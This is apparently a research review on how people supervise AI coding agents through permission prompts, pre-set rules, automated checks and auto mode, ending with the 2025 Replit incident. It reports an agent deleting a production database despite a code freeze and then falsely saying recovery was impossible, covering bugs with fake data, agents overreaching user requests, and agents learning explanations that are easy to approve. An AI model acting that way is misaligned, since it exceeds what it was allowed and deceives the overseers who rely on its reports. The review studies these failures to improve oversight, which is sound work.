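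The results by type of violation give less support to the theory behind the design. With the version arranged by consequence, people approved 22 of 80 requests whose danger lay in earlier steps, compared with 29 of 80 with the log in time order. For requests whose danger was visible in the action itself, they approved 7 of 40 and 10 of 40, respectively. The two reductions are nearly the same in percentage points, although only the first kind of request should require people to connect events. The layout may have helped in some other way, or people may have become more cautious.

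The design did not help with the hardest cases, where a violation depended on a connection across several steps. People approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either interface. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence is too short to explain how data passed through several files, and suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation. These groups of cases are small and overlap, so the breakdown is useful only for deciding what to test next.

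In real use, a program would have to find the consequence before anyone could display it. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records each tool call and tracks where every file's contents came from. If an agent writes a file after reading several others, the monitor treats the new file as derived from all of them. In 120 prepared cases with a violation, it detected 107, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. When part of the record was missing, it detected only 51 of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 69. Nobody has tested how people respond when the consequence statement is wrong, and showing them a confident but wrong statement could do more damage than having them read the log themselves.

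At 33 seconds each, a hundred prompts with such a note would take almost an hour to review. Participants rated both of the longer notes as much more demanding than the short description. Such notes are therefore better suited to a few consequential actions than to every shell command.

### Rules that people write in advance

Letting people decide once for a whole kind of action can reduce the number of prompts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same 18 actions in one day. The user's requests required 11 of these, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven, which Yan calls overreach, went beyond the requests and included buying an airport lounge pass and reading the user's private messages.

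One group decided whether to allow or deny each action. For a second group, a language model had reviewed the actions beforehand. Eight ran automatically, and the assistant asked about the other ten, which included all seven cases of overreach. A third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five of the required actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically for this group.

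| | Approve every action | Automated review, then ask | Rules set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts about overreach approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time per person | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

Most required actions went ahead in all three groups, so the differences in blocking do not come from one group denying everything. After adjustment, the people with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). They blocked 14.5 points less than the group with automated review, but that difference was no longer reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan added people to the rules group after random assignment ended. The result was similar among the participants assigned at random,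 although only 16 of them had rules.

The rules blocked less overreach mainly because they seldom determined whether an action could run. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The 245 cases of overreach in this group had the following outcomes.

| Rule | Cases | Went ahead | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Ask | 199 | 133 | 66 |
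| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |

People approved 133 of the 148 cases that went ahead. If they had denied prompts as often as the group asked to approve every action, they would have blocked about 61% of the overreach, slightly more than that group did. The difference came from how people answered the prompts, not from the rules.

The approval rate could be higher partly because of who saw the prompts. For instance, people who chose "never" for private information were probably cautious, and they were never asked about the private messages. But this can't explain the whole difference. Even if everyone who didn't see a prompt would have denied it, the rules group's approval rate would still be higher for each of the seven actions. For the lounge pass, it would be 19 of 35, or 54%, compared with 32% of those who approved every action.

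Yan did not ask participants for their reasons, so the study can't establish why people with rules approved more. They may have felt that setting the rules had already dealt with the risk, or they may have expected to say yes to most things when they chose "ask".

Approving overreach is not necessarily a mistake. All 31 people in the rules group who were prompted about calling the airport to confirm the flight approved the call, and many users would welcome one. Other approvals are harder to defend. Before the simulated day, participants had answered questions about similar actions. In 56 cases, someone with an "ask" rule was prompted about an action they had earlier said the assistant should never take, and in 24 of those cases they approved it.

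Broad categories made firm rules hard to set. A "never" rule for spending would have blocked the lounge pass but also the airport ride, and the "never" rules that people did set blocked 11 required actions. Both actions in the private information category were overreach, so a "never" rule would have had no drawback, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. Participants could not have known in advance that both actions would be overreach, and keeping the decision open may have seemed sensible. Yan suggests that the system could propose narrower rules based on repeated decisions, such as always allowing messages to one recipient.

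People who had to approve every action saw 18 prompts, seven of which concerned overreach. Automated review cut the prompts to ten and still showed people all seven of those. But people did not make much use of the reviewing model's judgment. Although they knew that the assistant would ask only when it was unsure, they approved 46% of the overreach, which is no better than the other group's 40%. If the reviewing model had blocked whatever it flagged, as Claude Code's check does, no overreach would have gone ahead. It would also have blocked the airport ride and two harmless deletions, so a person was still useful for those three.

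Approving every action blocked the most overreach of the three designs in this short session. It also required the most prompts, and the Anthropic study suggests that its advantage could shrink over a longer session. Automated review took the least time and blocked nearly as much. Rules set in advance reduced the number of prompts, but setting them took up much of the time saved. Participants felt about equally in control with all three designs, so their sense of control did not indicate how much overreach they had stopped.

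### Prompts with no way to defer

None of these experiments measured deferring separately from denying. Anthropic's vendor recorded whether testers approved the dangerous command, and Hossain and colleagues offered participants only approval or denial. In Yan's study, an "ask" rule postpones the decision, but the prompt that follows has only two buttons, "Allow" and "Deny". Someone who wanted to open a script first, or to find out whether the lounge pass was refundable, had to decide anyway. The results can't show how many approvals came from people who would have preferred to wait.

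*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveys agent products and finds that some offer only "allow" and "deny", while others let people edit an action's arguments or attach comments to an approval. A comment can set a condition, such as making a backup first. None of the surveyed options keeps the decision open while someone gathers more evidence.

Hossain and colleagues propose using such an option when their monitor returns "unknown". The interface could then pass the case to a person and state which evidence is missing. In their tests, the software blocked these cases instead, and agents completed only 76.7% of their harmless tasks when part of the record was missing.

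People seem to use an "unsure" option when they have one. For *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), three people each judged whether users had authorised 106 changes that an office agent might make, answering "yes", "no" or "unsure". They chose "unsure" in 75 of 318 ratings, or nearly a quarter. The raters were checking a test's labels and had no agent waiting for them, so operators under time pressure might choose "unsure" less often.

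## What usage records, surveys and an incident show

In the experiments, researchers planted the dangerous actions and so knew which ones they were. Records of the prompts that developers see at work don't identify the dangerous actions, but they come from real projects, where a bad approval can do lasting damage. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents.

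The 97% approval rate doesn't establish that many people click through without reviewing each command, because a careful operator also approves nearly everything when nearly everything is safe. Anthropic reads the rate as a sign that many people do click through, and it may well be right. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful. The table compares an operator who examines every request with one who rejects 3% at random.

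| | Examines every request | Rejects 3% at random |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests rejected, out of 100 | 90 | 3 |
| Harmless requests rejected, out of 9,900 | 210 | 297 |
| Share of all requests approved | 97% | 97% |

Given the approval rate, if one request in ten deserved rejection, people would be approving at least 70% of the bad ones. But Anthropic thinks most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, the automated check has blocked something in about 10% of sessions, which suggests that blocked actions are a small share of the total. The experiment in which paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands is better evidence of carelessness than the approval rate.

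Users' settings also suggest that people tire of prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules, such as `Bash(python:*)`, cover every program in a language and so allow almost anything. About 62% of users had switched prompts off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started with prompts off. Some of these users may have judged the risk acceptable, for instance because the agent was working in a sandbox.

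These settings also make the 97% harder to interpret, because it covers only the prompts that remain. A developer who has allowed all routine commands should see a riskier mix of prompts than one who has allowed none. Anthropic doesn't report whether such developers reject more often.

### Why people reject more plans than commands

People who paid equal attention to individual decisions and whole plans would still reject plans more often, because a plan contains many decisions. If a developer objected to 3% of individual decisions, and each plan contained 16 unrelated ones, the developer would object to something in about 39% of plans (1 − 0.97¹⁶). Real decisions aren't unrelated and plans vary in length, but the example shows that the gap between 3% and 39% can arise without a difference in care.

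Developers probably also take more care over plans, because a plan addresses what they most want to control. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from Caper's, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Asked why they step in while an agent works, 65% said it had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 54% said it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Only 34% said it was about to run a risky or destructive command. A developer can spot a misunderstanding in a plan without knowing what any command does.

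Rejecting a plan also wastes little work, since the agent hasn't carried it out yet, and a rejection may only be a request for changes. Someone might reject a plan because they want the tests in a different folder or because it would delete customer data, and Anthropic's figures don't separate these cases. They also don't show how long people spent reading, or whether the plans and commands they approved turned out well.

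People supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Resilient Cyber, a newsletter, describes an earlier set of Anthropic's usage data in which new users let the agent run without any approval prompts in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with about 750 sessions behind them. Interruptions also rose, from about 5% to 9% of turns, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent. Resilient Cyber sees a deliberate move from approving each step to watching and stepping in, while The Decoder stresses that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The Decoder also reports that experienced users may set more ambitious tasks. If so, their turns may be longer and leave more time for an interruption, so the rise to 9% may not mean that they watch more closely.

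### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the harm done under manual approval and under auto mode. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, all from accounts that had opted in to the use of their data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of the harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. On the severity scale, overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a production database 7, and leaking a company's entire source code 10. Harm of 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

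These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show how often an ordinary session ends in serious harm, and they may not show which mode does more harm. Suppose both modes have the same number of sessions, and the pipeline flags all 63 sessions in each mode that contain serious unrequested harm. If it flags 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions in total, the rates are 6.3% and 2.4%, although the harm is the same. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions of each kind the pipeline flagged. The pipeline may flag auto mode sessions more often because auto mode lets agents work for longer stretches, and a longer session may contain more to flag.

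Users were also not randomly assigned to a mode. In May and June, they had to turn auto mode on themselves, and Anthropic's original announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, recommended using it in isolated environments. Users who followed that advice kept auto mode away from production databases and approved actions there by hand. Manual sessions would then contain more serious harm even if people and the check were equally good at stopping it.

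If the grading model resembles the classifier in auto mode, it may miss the same harmful actions, which would make auto mode seem safer than it is. Anthropic doesn't name the grading model or compare its scores with people's.

Manual sessions can also include commands that nobody saw because the user's own rules allowed them. In auto mode, Claude Code sets aside the broadest of these rules and sends the commands they would have allowed to the classifier. The comparison is therefore partly between a classifier and a rule like `Bash(python:*)`, so it is weak evidence about how well people judge the prompts they read. It is more relevant to which mode should be the default, since a default has to work with the rules people write, but differences in users and tasks could still account for much of the gap.

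### Careful with code, less careful with actions

Usage records can't show whether the people who approve commands quickly are careless in general. Wu and colleagues asked the same developers how they review code and how they approve actions. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote, 64 (61%) also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers, the share was 67%. Careful code review therefore doesn't guarantee careful approval, though the sample is too small to rule out a real difference between the two groups in either direction.

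The 61% includes everyone who often does this for at least one of seven types of action. For individual types, the share of all respondents ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet, outside services or connected tools. Wu and colleagues also point out that quick approval can be reasonable when an action is familiar or low-risk, so these figures measure reported habits rather than errors.

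Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve four types of action without close review, including destructive commands and changes to production settings. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. This fits the experiments with effects reports, where a model made better decisions when it could see the changed lines. But only six of the 76 links Wu and colleagues tested between review habits and approvals were statistically significant, and one of those went in the opposite direction, with people who consulted documentation more likely to approve the reading of secrets without close review.

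Of the developers who were aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who weren't. The link remained after adjustment for how often and how long developers had used agents, which could have affected both their awareness and their approval habits. Developers working on safety-critical systems also reported more approval without close review for six of the seven types of action.

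Learning about incidents seems unlikely to make people careless. People who let agents act freely may instead know of more incidents because they are more likely to see something go wrong. Some developers may also rely on watching the agent and stepping in, as 57% said they do. A survey taken at one point in time can't show which explanation is right, but it gives little reason to expect that warning people about agents will be enough to make them read prompts.

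Wu and colleagues also asked what would make developers willing to give agents more autonomy, and sorted 175 written answers into four categories. An answer could belong to more than one category.

| What developers wanted | Share of answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable work | 66% | The agent checks its own work and fits it to the project |
| Observable work | 35% | A lasting log of actions that people can review |
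| Bounded work | 34% | Limits on what the agent may access, change or delete |
| Reversible work | 19% | A way to undo each change cleanly |

In 59% of the answers, developers asked for at least one of the last three. One respondent would give an agent broad freedom if it couldn't easily create "a large, silent failure". Although some developers wanted logs, only 20% of the developers said they logged or audited what their agents did.

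### How people read a request

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied what people do when a prompt appears by interviewing 18 practitioners and then surveying 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. Many looked at only part of a request, such as the file it named (31.8%) or the command or title (25.2%). A program that writes notes should therefore put the decisive fact in one of those places.

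People probably overstate how careful they are in such answers. When asked about attention in general, 70.1% of the same respondents said they paid close attention to permissions, well above the share who said they read requests carefully.

A third of respondents (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. The interviews suggest that what researchers and companies usually call approval fatigue has several causes, with different remedies. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, found that the requests were all similar, and "stopped caring". That person had learned that prompts are nearly always harmless. Rest wouldn't change that belief, but fewer harmless prompts might. Another described having three hours to deliver something and reading nothing. Fewer prompts would help there too, but the underlying problem is the deadline. A third found reading and approving each request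 exhausting, which is fatigue in the ordinary sense.

The cause also matters for systems that learn from past approvals. If someone has allowed the same command fifty times, a program might infer that they always want it allowed. Salerno and colleagues warn that the approvals may instead reflect fatigue or time pressure. If so, a program that treated them as a preference would keep allowing the command because of the person's inattention.

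Among respondents, 76.6% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. They also cared about whether they could undo an action, so Salerno and colleagues propose that prompts state whether a rollback is possible and how it would work. The reversibility field of the migration note gives this information.

Most respondents (57.9%) wanted a lasting record of the agent's activity, but 42.1% said they sometimes skipped or only partly read its reasoning because they were short of time, tired or had too much information. These answers are compatible because people want to be able to look something up later without having to read it all now.

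Interviewees also found it unclear what "deny" covers. One had refused several requests from an agent that was supposed to ask for permission. The agent stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether its new route respected the refusals. Users usually want the agent to find another route, but someone who refuses access to a password file may mean either that the agent should not read that file or that it should not attempt anything that needs the password. Salerno and colleagues suggest that tools let people choose between rejecting one action and the whole approach.

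In the migration example, "do not change the table by any route" rejects an approach, which is much harder for software to enforce than a rejection of one command. A harness can easily block one command, but to block an approach it has to recognise when a different command would have the same effect. For example, there are many ways to delete a file.

### Skills that fade and checks that don't tire

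A break can restore attention, but lost skill takes longer to rebuild. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (August 2026), Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that overseeing agents erodes the abilities it requires. They build on an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, yet the operator still has to take over in the rare and difficult cases.

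Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that agents make this worse because users have to pursue their own goal while also approving steps, following a plan and foreseeing side effects. The interfaces are organised around the agent's processing rather than what a person needs to judge it. They also describe a feedback loop. A tired overseer approves a fluent explanation without checking it, the developer's training process counts the approval as success, and later versions of the agent learn to produce explanations that are easy to approve. This resembles OpenAI's account of o3, whose false claims had satisfied its graders.

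The argument is plausible, but much of the evidence comes from other kinds of work. The cited evidence includes early findings that people who wrote essays with a language model showed reduced brain connectivity. Writing essays is very different from checking shell commands, and a measurement taken during a task can't establish a lasting loss of skill. The surveys and usage records can't establish one either, because none of them tested the same people's ability to spot errors before and after months of working with agents.

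Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi dispute the idea that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions, and that agents are changing faster than people can adapt. They say better explanations and logs help but don't solve the problem, because these still depend on a reader with the skill and energy to use them.

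They propose remedies for both the makers of agents and the organisations that use them. The table applies some of these to the migration.

| Remedy | What it might mean for the migration |
|---|---|
| Commit to a view first | The developer lists the software that reads the phone column before seeing the note. |
| Ask a question at a high-stakes moment | The prompt asks what assumption the approval rests on. |
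| Plant known errors | A test note contains a wrong row count. A reviewer who misses it gets a break or more training. |
| Separate the roles | Someone who doesn't benefit from finishing the job approves it. |
| Practise without the agent | The developer sometimes writes a migration by hand. |

The first remedy looks promising for notes because the developer's list would exist before the agent's words could influence it, and any difference between the list and the agent's words would show where to look. But the remedies have drawbacks, some of which Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi acknowledge. Measuring how long people spend on each approval is a form of workplace surveillance, and managers could use the data to judge staff. Early evidence also suggests that people dislike systems that make them rely less on AI. The researchers have not tested the remedies together on people who oversee agents,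 and a developer who works alone can't separate the roles.

Anthropic has a different answer to the same problem. It argues that people asked to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day will let something important through, so an automated check, which doesn't get tired, should make most of them. In one of its examples, an employee asked for read-only access to billing data, the agent chose a role with full control of the account, and the check caught the mismatch. Gusto adopted auto mode because prompt fatigue was pushing its engineers to switch off permission checks entirely. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several Claude Code plans on 14 August 2026, and in October announced the same for most of its other Claude apps. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

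The two positions overlap, since Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also want automated checks to reserve people's attention for decisions that need judgement. They disagree about what happens to a reviewer who is seldom needed. Anthropic's advice relies on a developer who has left a thousand routine actions to the check still being able to judge an important production migration. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi expect that developer to be out of practice. Neither side has data on this. A developer who has approved a thousand routine prompts by reflex hasn't had much practice either, so the automated check may erode skill less than Bainbridge's argument implies. A company that follows Anthropic's advice could still have its developers make some production changes by hand.

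### The Replit deletion

Operators can follow the advice to review production changes only if the agent stops and asks. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, was building an app with an agent from Replit, whose service builds software from conversation. By SaaStr's account, nine days into the work the agent deleted the production database without asking, including 1,206 records on executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission. But the freeze existed only as an instruction in the conversation, and the agent had direct access to the live data because development and production shared one database.

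According to a 19 July post by Lemkin, quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), the agent then wrongly told him that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible, but the rollback worked. The Stack reported that Replit's quick-start guide stated that a rollback also reverses changes to the database.

SaaStr lists the false claim under deception, but the agent may have made it out of ignorance. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". Missing documentation would not explain Lemkin's other complaint, that the agent covered up bugs with fake data and false reports about a test.

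Tests of agents' reports mostly look for exaggerated success, but here the agent exaggerated the damage. It told Lemkin, "I destroyed months of work in seconds" (Fortune, 2025), although the app was nine days old. An operator may be less inclined to doubt an admission of failure than a claim of success. The agent also said it had panicked when its queries came back empty. Much of the press coverage repeated this explanation, though it is no more trustworthy than the agent's statement about the rollback.

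Lemkin could have lost the data by believing the agent's claim that recovery was impossible. A rollback would also have discarded any later changes to the app. But if the database was worth 100 and the later changes 2, a rollback was worth trying unless its chance of success was below 2%. The agent's word alone could not justify being that certain a rollback would fail. A better note would have read, "Recovery: impossible according to the agent; rollback not tried; documentation not checked." Lemkin later told Fortune that, in hindsight, he should have challenged what the agent said.

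The main facts are fairly secure, because both sides confirm the deletion and Lemkin corrected the claim about recovery even though this contradicted the earlier posts. The details are less certain, because most of them come from Lemkin's posts and screenshots, and SaaStr's account includes no log of the agent's commands. Accounts of the recovery also differ. Fortune credits Lemkin with restoring the data by hand, while an article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit. These could both be true if Lemkin used Replit's rollback function. The case shows that an agent can wrongly report a loss as permanent and that its user may at first believe it, but not how often this happens. Agents have also changed a great deal since 2025.

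Replit responded within days. NDTV reports that Masad promised a refund, an investigation and a planning mode in which the agent can discuss changes but not make them. Replit also began to separate development databases from production ones and gave the agent access to its documentation. Of these changes, the separation does most to prevent a repeat, because it works even when the agent is mistaken or the user is not paying attention. SaaStr doubts that the planning mode would enforce a code freeze.
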